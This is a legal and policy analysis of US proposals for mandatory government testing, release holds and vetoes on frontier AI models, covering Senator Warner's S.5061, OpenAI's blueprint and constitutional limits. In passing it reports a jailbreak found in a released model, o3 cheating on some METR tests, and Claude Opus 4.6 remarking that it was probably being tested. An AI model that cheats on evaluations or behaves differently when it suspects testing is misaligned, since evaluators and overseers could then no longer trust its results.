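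Even with the Remote Access Security Act, export law would be an odd basis for release authority. It restricts access by foreigners, and it stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to identify which of their staff and systems would need nationality checks. A developer that could perform such checks could obey the next order and still sell to Americans, including those who wanted to use the model to attack a hospital. Export law also gives Commerce no general right to test a model before its release.

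### Wartime and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a stronger claim to information. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports and records from companies and inspect their property when this helps to administer the act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the act to require developers to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also had to report who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

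Commerce proposed to collect this information every quarter, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that revoking the order discarded a tool designed to reveal the kind of risk the administration reacted to in June 2026.

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on tests, but it did not make them hand over models. A future president might argue that the act's power to inspect property covers running a model. The president can also require companies to fill defence orders ahead of other customers, and might try to use such an order to get testing access. Opponents could object that checking a commercial chatbot for dangerous abilities has little to do with the act's purpose of keeping the armed forces supplied. The act also does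 not plainly let the government make a company wait before selling a product to the public. And because Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, it is a poor basis for a permanent testing system.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury has used the act to stop American firms from providing some cloud services to Russia, so it covers remote services more readily than export law does. It does not cover one American selling model access to another.

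The act also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Harvard Law Review considers the emergency powers an even weaker legal basis for the June order than export law, in part because a model's answers may count as informational materials. The Treasury could reply that its rules protect works that already exist, whereas a model writes its answers on request. In February 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder for presidents to read the act broadly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs.

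### The reach of Congress

Congress could avoid these difficulties by passing a law that expressly covers frontier models and states what officials may do. No court has ruled on such a law, so lawyers must reason from cases about marijuana, encryption software, hotels and pesticides.

Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce should be enough to support a new law. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole affected the national market. Selling access to a model in all 50 states is an easier case. A developer's best counterargument would concern a model it uses only internally. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a majority of the justices concluded that the commerce power does not allow Congress to force people into a market they have stayed out of. But frontier developers already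 buy chips, electricity and labour on national markets, so they would struggle to rely on that ruling. The argument is the same whether Congress requires access to a model, delays its release or bans it.

### Free speech

The First Amendment is a harder test and raises the question of whether a model is speech. The closest precedents also come from export control. In the 1990s the government required people to get a licence before posting certain encryption code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on expression before it takes place. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange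 ideas.

Weights are less like speech than source code is, since nobody can read them to learn an idea. The government can also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Developers can answer that a language model produces words, and that the public has a right to read them. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, though that ruling does not bind other courts.

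If courts treat a release as speech, they could strike down either a ban or a hold. The leading case on prior restraint is *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government would reply that it wants to stop models from carrying out cyberattacks, regardless of any opinions in their output. Courts are more lenient with laws that restrict speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court applied a version of that more lenient test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government's argument is stronger for hacking, where the model itself can do the damage, than for biology, where the danger may come from information the model gives a reader.

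A time-limited hold is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than an open-ended licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for approving films because a distributor could wait indefinitely for a decision. The Court required that any restraint before a court ruling be brief, that the censor bear the burden of proof, and that a judge decide promptly. A 30-day hold that ended in automatic approval would meet much of this standard if the government had to go to court to extend it. Developers who publish their weights would probably have the strongest free-speech claim, since posting a file for anyone to study resembles the publication of code in *Bernstein*, but their releases are also the ones for which a hold matters most.

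Mandatory access should survive more easily, since it does not prevent a developer from saying anything. A developer that had to write reports could object that this was compelled speech. It might cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which an appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and other contested content. Handing over a model for testing is closer to *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that requiring law schools to admit military recruiters regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech. Congress could safely require access and measured facts, but it would run more legal risk if it made developers publish their views on whether their models could cause a catastrophe.

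### Searches and trade secrets

Mandatory access is more open to challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. A hold or a ban involves no search. The government can inspect "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant, as the Supreme Court held in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a car-dismantling yard. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car dismantling. It struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. Officials could argue that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as car dismantling, but AI has no long history of close regulation, so Congress would be wise to give developers the chance to seek such a review. It could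 also make testing a condition of release, as it does for new drugs, so that companies submit their models and no inspector has to enter their offices.

Developers might also argue that compulsory access takes their trade secrets without compensation. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the government its research data to get permission to sell pesticides, and it objected to a law that let officials use the data to consider other companies' applications and publish some of it. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but said that whether there was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Using or disclosing secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality, could be a taking. This did not apply to data submitted after Congress changed the terms in 1978,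 because Monsanto knew the new conditions and chose to apply.

A testing law could therefore set its terms in advance and treat the right to sell a frontier model as the benefit a developer gets for accepting them. The best counterargument is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit and distinguished them from dangerous pesticides. Whether a court would treat a model like the pesticides might depend on what testers find. Confidential testing keeps a developer's trade secrets intact, so the main risk is disclosure or use for other purposes. A short delay to release is unlikely to be a taking, since the Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month freeze on building was not automatically one. A permanent ban would be more open to challenge, although the developer could often still use the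 model internally or sell a safer version. A developer that won a takings claim would usually receive compensation, and the law would remain in force.

### How clearly Congress must write

Congress can leave the details of a testing system to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for breaking this rule since 1935, and it upheld another broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). So an agency could probably set capability thresholds and update the tests. Some justices want a stricter rule and would have more reason to object to a law that let officials ban any model they considered "unsafe" without defining the word.

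The major questions doctrine is a greater risk for officials who go beyond what Congress wrote. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. If Congress required only access to models, an agency could not safely infer a power to delay releases, let alone ban them. Lutnick's use of a 2018 export law to shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users is open to the same objection. The government's best answer is that the doctrine does not apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in *Consumers' Research* that the Court had not applied it in that area, but he wrote only for himself. A law that plainly named each power it granted would largely avoid the dispute.

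## What would mandatory access achieve without a power to block release?

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would require developers to let the government test their most capable models, but developers could still release a model whatever the testers found. One is a Senate bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee, and the other comes from OpenAI.

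### Senator Warner's bill

Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) in the Senate on 21 July. It had no cosponsors at the end of August, according to PRIA's bill-tracker summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait* that on 24 September Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before release. Congress has not enacted such a bill.

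Under section 3(c), a developer must give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. Access includes the software needed to run the model and its weights, which could be stolen. In August, a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

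The bill applies to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This is much broader than the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409, and the words "could be modified" might extend it to a modest model that somebody could retrain. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would decide how to determine which capabilities count. But section 3(c) has no start date of its own, so it would presumably take effect when the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board. Until the board finished its work, developers would have to guess whether they were breaking the law.

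After testing a model, the NSA's director would "share relevant guidance" to inform "voluntary vendor actions", so the developer would not have to follow it. The guidance would cover threats to the model itself and what foreign actors could do with the model, such as attacking critical infrastructure or designing weapons. The clause does not mention domestic criminals.

### What the fine punishes

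Under section 3(e)(3), "whoever violates subsection (c)" must pay at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". This wording leaves some doubt about whether a developer may release a model before receiving the guidance.

The developer in the earlier example plans to release its model, which can break into an electricity company's control systems, on 1 March 2027. It has to give the NSA access by 8 February. Suppose it does, but the NSA has not finished testing by 1 March.

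One can argue that the developer must keep waiting for guidance. The fine is based on the number of days without guidance, which would be odd if developers did not need it. Warner's summary of the bill, in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), describes an "NSA-led mandatory pre-deployment testing process", and testing is hardly mandatory if a developer can release the model first. On this reading, developers do not have to follow the guidance but must obtain it before release, so S.5061 creates a hold with no end date.

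The case for letting the developer release is stronger. A developer owes the fine only if it violates subsection (c), which requires access, not guidance, so a developer that gave access on 8 February has complied. On this reading, the reference to guidance only determines how long the fine runs for a developer that gave access late or not at all. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, reads the bill in much this way. It calls the scheme a "mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" and points out that release does not depend on the NSA completing its tests. Courts also tend to resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the person who would pay it. After *Freedman v. Maryland*, they would be wary of reading half a sentence in a penalty clause as an indefinite ban on release.

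Even on this milder reading, the bill briefly delays release, because the developer has to wait 21 days after giving access. The two readings have different effects if the NSA is late. On the milder one, the developer releases the model on 1 March and may receive the guidance after customers have started using it. On the stricter one, the developer can't release the model until the NSA responds, and the bill sets no deadline for the agency and provides no way to appeal. An understaffed NSA could then block a release without deciding to. Congress could amend the bill to clarify whether a developer that gave access on time may release after 21 days.

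The penalty is also strange for developers that do break the rule, because the minimum fine depends on how quickly the NSA sends guidance. Suppose a developer does not give access until 22 February and still releases on 1 March. If the NSA sends guidance on 11 March, the developer owes at least $1 million for ten days. If the NSA takes until 1 June, the minimum rises to $9.2 million for the same offence. In both cases the fine stops growing when the guidance arrives, even if the NSA warns that the model could black out a city and the developer changes nothing.

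Before starting an enforcement action, the attorney general must notify the developer and give it seven days to show that it has both withdrawn the model and given the NSA access. A developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but may be unable to withdraw one whose weights it has published. Section 3(c) would presumably apply again to a relaunch, so the developer would have to give the NSA 21 days with the model before relaunching it.

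The bill does not make clear whether complying cancels the fine for earlier days. If complying does cancel it, a developer could release a model without telling the NSA, sell it until the notice came, then withdraw it and pay nothing. The minimum fine for a whole year would be $36.5 million, which a company with billions in revenue might accept, though the bill sets no maximum.

### OpenAI's alternative

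OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but the company now wants a tester without the power to license. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would then decide what to do, and would have to publish the findings and its response.

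| | S.5061 | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | NSA | CAISI |
| When the duty begins | When the bill becomes law | When CAISI has enough expertise and capacity |
| Time for testing | At least 21 days before release | A period for Congress to set |
| If testing is unfinished | Probably free to release | Free to release "without penalty" |
| Who learns the findings | The developer; the bill does not require publication | The public |
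| Duty to fix problems | None | None |

The blueprint avoids the ambiguity in Warner's bill, but its deadline has a drawback. In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Developers can easily cause such a rush. On 22 September alone, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. Khan would prefer a missed deadline to trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

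The start date is another weakness. The duty would begin only once CAISI is ready, but OpenAI does not say who would decide that. If Congress underfunded CAISI, mandatory testing might never start. CAISI would probably be short of experts rather than computing power, because it has to compete with AI companies to hire them, and running tests takes far less computing power than training a model.

### How a finding could change a release

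Testers can warn people who might be attacked with a model's help. S.5061 would have the NSA let operators of critical infrastructure, and the firms that write their software, try models against their own systems before public release. In the example, the electricity company could find and fix the flaw in its control systems in February, and the developer could release the model safely on 1 March. Anthropic already does something similar through Project Glasswing.

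Warnings are probably the best reason to require access without a veto, at least for cyberattacks. But the NSA's testing and the operators' fixes would have to fit into the same 21 days, and a utility may need longer to update equipment that it can't easily switch off. The NSA also exploits software flaws for espionage, so it has a reason to keep some of them secret. An interagency process decides which flaws the government discloses, and S.5061 would only make agencies review whether that process can handle the number of flaws that AI finds. Warnings would help less against biological threats, since nobody can vaccinate a population in three weeks.

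A finding could also expose the developer to lawsuits. Negligence depends largely on what a company could foresee and how much care it took, and a developer that ignored a written warning would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a Ford Pinto fire, partly because Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel system was weak. In its blueprint, OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability. The liability shield in S.5061 protects companies that share threat information under a different section, not those that submit models for testing. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

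The threat of a lawsuit depends on the victims seeing the finding. If the NSA classified its guidance, a jury might never read it, whereas any lawyer could read OpenAI's published findings. A developer could also use a favourable report in its own defence. Liability is also a poor deterrent for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

Buyers may put pressure on developers sooner. OpenAI wants federal agencies to keep unevaluated frontier models off government systems. The federal government has bought cloud services on similar terms for years through FedRAMP, a security-assessment programme that cloud companies join because they want the sales. Congress is considering other uses of the government's buying power. Warner's separate SAFE AI Act would stop agencies from buying models unless tests showed that the models could not generate child sexual abuse material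 or non-consensual intimate images. A bipartisan Senate bill would impose reporting requirements on the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

OpenAI's purchasing rule, however, would penalize a developer only for skipping the evaluation, so a model with alarming results would still satisfy it. The SAFE AI Act is stricter because the result determines whether agencies can buy the model.

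Publicity could influence private customers in the same way. American regulators have published crash-test ratings since the late 1970s, and car makers have redesigned vehicles to earn more stars, although a car with a poor rating can still go on sale. But a driver can understand a star rating more easily than a report on a model's hacking ability, and a detailed report might help hackers. Under the blueprint, the developer would publish the findings itself, so Congress would need to let CAISI correct a misleading account.

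Finally, officials can use a finding to invoke other laws, as Commerce did when it suspended Fable 5 a day after Amazon reported its researchers' findings. LawAI, a legal research institute, called this a "de facto licensing regime". Mandatory testing would regularly give officials such findings, and nothing in section 3 of S.5061 prevents the NSA from passing them to Commerce. Warner and four other senators complained in August about the White House's ad hoc directives, according to his office (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Yet his bill would supply more findings without limiting how officials could use them.

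### Would developers ignore the findings?

Critics of both proposals doubt that a finding will achieve much if nobody has to act on it. Khan argues that "mandatory" testing becomes close to advisory when the tester cannot stop a release, and that this matters most for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo. Warner's own argument for S.5061 supports this doubt. According to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), the senator blamed the worst national-security failures, in his prepared speech, on people who "recognize a threat but fail to act". S.5061 would help officials recognise a threat but let the developer decide whether to act on it.

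The Fable 5 case partly supports this objection, since Anthropic withdrew the model only when Commerce ordered it to. But the dispute over how serious that jailbreak was also shows why a developer might reasonably refuse. A tester's mistake does much less harm when the developer can reject the finding, so advisory testing makes most sense while test methods are unreliable. It makes less sense for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because one wrong refusal might do more harm than many unnecessary delays.

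Advisory testing could at least show how often developers ignore sound advice, which would help Congress decide whether officials need more power. The blueprint would create a public record of such cases, but S.5061 does not require the NSA to tell even the congressional intelligence committees which warnings developers rejected.

### Would access grow into a veto?

Opponents of a veto worry, by contrast, that officials who can inspect every model will eventually get the power to block one. If a model that the NSA had tested later caused a disaster, voters would ask why the agency had let it through. Warner has compared pre-release testing to safety standards for drugs and cars (Belmore, 2026, *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers*), and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine without approval. OpenAI's blueprint would leave CAISI free to take on "new responsibilities"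 as risks emerge. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-September, less than two months after Warner introduced S.5061, Senate negotiators already wanted a power to block unsafe models.

Mandatory access would not inevitably grow into a power to block release. The Biden administration began requiring developers to report safety-test results in early 2024, as Boak (2024) described in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. That duty had not become a veto when Trump revoked the underlying order a year later, although a year is a short trial. A formal veto would also probably need a new law because of the major questions doctrine. If Congress passed one after seeing developers ignore serious warnings, supporters of a veto would say that the testing had worked.

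It is harder to prevent mandatory access from informally growing into a power to block release. Congress could add to section 3 of S.5061 the clause in Executive Order 14409 that disclaims any licensing requirement, but that clause did not stop Commerce from suspending Fable 5 under a different law ten days later. A rule limiting how other agencies may use test findings would protect developers better, though it could also slow the government's response to a real danger.

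## How long should a hold last, and what should end it?

A hold delays a model's release so that testers can finish their work and officials can warn people who might be attacked. Most of the debate is about the number of days, but the actual delay also depends on what obliges a developer to notify the government, when the hold begins, what pauses it, what happens when it expires, and which later changes to the model start a new one. A nominal 45-day hold could therefore keep a model back for ten days or three months.

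### The 45-day bill

On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) had cosponsored the bill, and Andy Kim (D-New Jersey) spoke for it. It would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans, report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger, and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner's July bill, S.5061, would set that period at 21 days and give the access to the NSA.

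The 45 days would act as a hold because a developer who gave access on 15 January 2027 could not lawfully release the model before 1 March. How much time the developer lost would depend on which version the board accepted. If an unfinished version counted, the developer could keep training while the testers worked, and the rule would amount to little more than advance notice. The developer would have to wait 45 days to release a finished model if only the final version counted. Roll Call's summary doesn't specify which version would count, and it mentions no power to delay release after day 45.

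Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and the request failed. Cruz said that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state laws, described AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". None of these objections concerned the length of the wait. A hold could easily include a role for a judge, who would decide whether officials may extend it.

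Cruz said he was still working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic AI risks. But that morning, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing his own bill, but expected Congress to be away until after the election.

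### Starting and pausing the clock

Three kinds of federal review already have deadlines. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department review large mergers, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews plans to test new drugs on people, and a Treasury-led committee known as CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

| Review | Clock | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
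| Mergers | Usually 30 days. If officials demand more information, the wait lasts until 30 days after the companies supply it. | The companies may merge, but the government can still sue. |
| New-drug trials | 30 days | The trial may begin. |
| Foreign investment | 45 days, then up to 45 more for an investigation (60 in extraordinary circumstances), then 15 for the president to decide | The deal has no protection from a later order to undo it. |

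The review period for a drug starts when the FDA receives the application. For a merger, it usually starts when both companies have filed complete papers. For a foreign investment, it starts only after officials accept the filing, which can follow weeks of questions about a draft. AI developers would prefer the first rule. Testers have good reason to prefer one of the others, because they can't test a model properly if the password fails or the developer allows only a few hundred queries a day.

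S.5061 provides no way to decide whether a developer has handed over everything it should. If officials alone decided, they could postpone the start of the hold indefinitely. Congress could instead give them five working days to list anything missing, and count the hold from the day of delivery if they listed nothing.

Pausing the clock on a hold is reasonable when the developer stops answering questions or swaps in a different version of the model. It is harder to justify when the delay is the government's fault. The deadlines for foreign-investment reviews stop running when Congress fails to fund the government. In 2025 such a shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November. Suppose a developer had submitted a model on the first day, under a 45-day hold, and the testers had been sent home. The testers would have had about two days with the model before the hold expired if the clock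 had kept running, while the developer would have waited 88 days if it had paused. Congress could avoid this choice by classing the testers as staff who keep working through a shutdown.

### When time runs out

Deemed approval, which lets a release go ahead if officials miss the deadline, protects developers from an agency that is slow, understaffed or nervous. An official who lets a dangerous model through may lose their career, while few people will hear about a harmless model released two months late, so without a deadline officials have good reason to ask for more tests.

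The opposite rule treats the lack of a decision as a refusal. A bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying an advanced model commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). If the testers fell behind, the model would stay off the market. Supporters can argue that this gives the company a reason to help the testers finish, because the company bears the consequences of the delay. If a missed deadline counts as approval instead, a developer may gain by withholding help until the deadline passes.

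"Deemed approval" can be a misleading name for what happens in merger review when the 30 days run out. The companies may close the deal, but officials have not found it lawful and can challenge it years later. An AI law could treat a missed deadline the same way, so that a developer could not advertise a model as government-approved just because the testers ran out of time. Foreign-investment review leaves companies more exposed. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without asking for clearance, and almost three years later Trump ordered it to sell. The threat of such an order might make a developer careful with a hosted model, but it would be useless once people had downloaded the weights.

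The FDA's timetable for drug trials combines the two rules in a way that would suit AI. If the FDA says nothing for 30 days, a trial can begin. But if it finds a serious problem and imposes a clinical hold, the trial cannot start until the agency says so, even if the agency is late in answering the company's reply. Under a similar system for AI models, slow testers could not block a release by doing nothing, but a documented danger would delay the release until somebody had dealt with the danger. The system would also need a way to challenge the finding, which S.5061 lacks, as King & Spalding point out.

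Formal deadlines can also stretch. When merger officials are close to finishing on day 30, companies often withdraw their filing and submit it again, which gives the officials another 30 days. The companies do this voluntarily because the alternative may be a demand for documents that takes months to satisfy. AI developers would face the same pressure if officials could impose something worse than a delay. A law might allow officials one extension of, say, 30 days if they give written reasons, and require them to ask a judge for any more time.

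### How long useful tests take

A computer can ask a model thousands of virology questions and mark the answers overnight. Testing safeguards takes longer, because people have to think of ways to attack them. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026. If the total was 3,000 hours, ten people working 40 hours a week would have needed seven and a half weeks, and 40 people would have needed less than two. So a legislature can't choose a sensible number of days without knowing roughly how many testers there will be. Despite all this testing, Amazon was reporting a way past the safeguards two days after launch, and more time before release would not necessarily have uncovered it.

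Outside evaluators have usually spent weeks testing a model. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and about four with GPT-5 that summer. That was enough time to estimate how long a software task each model could complete, and to catch o3 cheating on some of the tests, though METR warned that its time with o3 had been relatively short. In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a different problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output included so many remarks about probably being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real behaviour without substantial further experiments, which ten more days of the same tests would not have provided.

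The slowest tests involve human volunteers. Between June and August 2025, researchers at Active Site ran a trial with 153 novices to see whether AI models helped them do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. Such a trial gives much better evidence about biological danger than a quiz, but recruiting and training people and running their experiments takes months.

| Window | Origin | Latest handover for release on 1 March 2027 | What testers could probably do |
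|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | S.5061 | 8 February | Automated tests and a short attack on the safeguards; about as long as METR had with o3 |
| 30 days | Executive Order 14409, as a voluntary maximum | 30 January, if trusted partners receive the model on 1 March | The same with more depth; about as long as METR had with GPT-5 |
| 45 days | Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | 15 January | A full round of tests, then a second look after the developer's fixes |
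| 90 days | Early version of Executive Order 14409 | 1 December 2026 | Perhaps a small trial with volunteers, if they were already recruited |

According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the executive order would make American companies less competitive, and then dropped the 90-day window.

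On this evidence, 21 days is enough to detect an obvious danger but leaves hardly any time to fix it and test again. The main reason to allow 45 days is to make room for that second round. Ninety days is hard to defend as a general rule, since most tests would finish well before then and the best biological trials might still overrun. Researchers can run those trials on earlier models to learn which quick tests predict their results well.

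### Thirty tests a year

A longer hold also means more models in testing at the same time. Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year, 30 in total. The average number in testing is the number of tests that start each day multiplied by the days each test takes. If each test takes 45 days, that is 30 ÷ 365 × 45, or about 3.7 models. The average would be 1.7 with 21-day tests and 7.4 with 90-day tests. At 90 days, each developer would also have to submit its next model before it could release the previous one, because it launches one about every 61 days.

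Four teams, each testing one model at a time, could keep up with an average of 3.7 models in testing at once. They could complete about 32 tests a year, but they would be busy 92% of the time and would take very long to recover whenever several models arrived together. If developers submit models at random times and the teams test them in order, a model waits about two months on average before testing starts. A fifth team cuts the average wait to about eight days. With three teams, the backlog would grow by about six models a year.

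Real releases probably cluster more than random ones would, because developers watch each other. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on a single day in September 2026. If all five developers submitted two models in the same fortnight, ten models would need testing at once. Under deemed approval, some would reach the public before a team had started testing them. If silence counted as refusal instead, developers at the back of the queue would wait for months through no fault of their own.

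Congress could reduce the bunching of submissions by requiring developers to say, perhaps three months ahead, when they expect to submit a model. A forecast would place little burden on developers and give testers time to borrow staff. It would have to be confidential because competitors would want to see it.

### Updates and urgent fixes

The queue also depends on what counts as a new model, because developers change their models constantly. If each of the five developers also released one update a month, and every update needed a 45-day test, the government would have 90 tests a year and about 11 running at once. If updates needed only a five-day check, they would add less than one to the original average of 3.7 tests running at once.

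A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft uses this phrase for reports, not holds, but a hold could use it too. Somebody would have to define "substantial". More training is an obvious candidate, but a developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by letting it work longer on each problem, connecting it to new tools or removing a filter. A developer could also split one large upgrade into ten small ones.

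A better trigger would compare each update with the last version the government tested, even if the developer had released others since. The developer would rerun a standard set of tests, and the clock would restart if scores for dangerous abilities had risen by more than a set amount or safeguards had weakened. This relies on the developer to run the tests honestly, so officials would need to repeat some of them without warning.

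Urgent security fixes need an exemption. Suppose a developer discovers that a simple phrase gets past its model's safeguards, and writes a filter to block it the same afternoon. If the filter had to wait 45 days, the developer would have to leave the flaw open or withdraw the model. Anthropic had already withdrawn Fable 5 when it trained a new filter in June 2026. If a 45-day hold had applied to the repaired model from 30 June, the public would have waited until 14 August instead of 1 July.

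In a drug trial, a company may change the trial at once to remove an immediate danger to participants, provided it tells the FDA afterwards. An AI law could likewise let a developer install a fix immediately, provided it notifies the testers within a day and lets them check the fix while it is in use. The exemption should cover only changes that tighten safeguards or close a security hole. Otherwise a developer might include a more capable model in the same update and call it all a patch.

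### The risk of rushed tests

A fixed end date can make testing worse. Testers who know that the hold ends on 1 March will start with whatever they can finish by then and drop the slow experiments. If they see something odd on 26 February, they have to choose between reporting a suspicion they haven't fully checked and saying nothing. The developer may have booked advertising for the launch by then, and will not welcome an unconfirmed report.

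The single extension described above would help with late discoveries. Letting testers end a hold early, as merger officials and the FDA can, would also help. Without that option, a model with no new dangerous abilities would be held as long as one that can hack into a power station.

Suppose testers screened all 30 models for ten days, cleared 24 of them, and kept the other six for a total of 60 days each. They would do 600 days of testing a year, compared with 1,350 if every model took 45 days, and the average number of tests under way would fall from 3.7 to 1.6. The six most worrying models would each get 15 more days of testing than under the flat 45-day rule, and the other 24 would come out five weeks sooner. The plan's weakness is that a new model can look harmless in its first ten days because nobody has yet learned how to get the best out of it, so officials would need to retest some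 of the models they had cleared.

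## Who should be able to stop a release, and on what evidence?

When a hold ends, the developer may release the model unless somebody has the power to stop it. American bills and drafts would give that power to the commerce secretary, the homeland security secretary or a federal judge. They also differ on whether officials may act on a danger they foresee or must wait until something has gone wrong.

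### The American proposals

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would require the Energy Department to start testing models within 90 days of enactment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which range from loss of control to serious erosion of civil liberties. Nextgov described the bill as keeping models off the market until they met safety criteria, but LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a ban on releases by developers that refuse to take part or that withhold materials such as code, training data and weights. By that account, a model could do badly in the tests and still be released. Developers that did not cooperate would owe at least $1 million for each day of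 violation.

Licensing might follow later. The department would have to draft a plan for permanent oversight, and the bill's text on Congress.wiki lists licensing requirements among the things the plan should recommend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, supports the bill as a first step. It argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the bill would set a precedent for imposing burdens on AI development when necessary.

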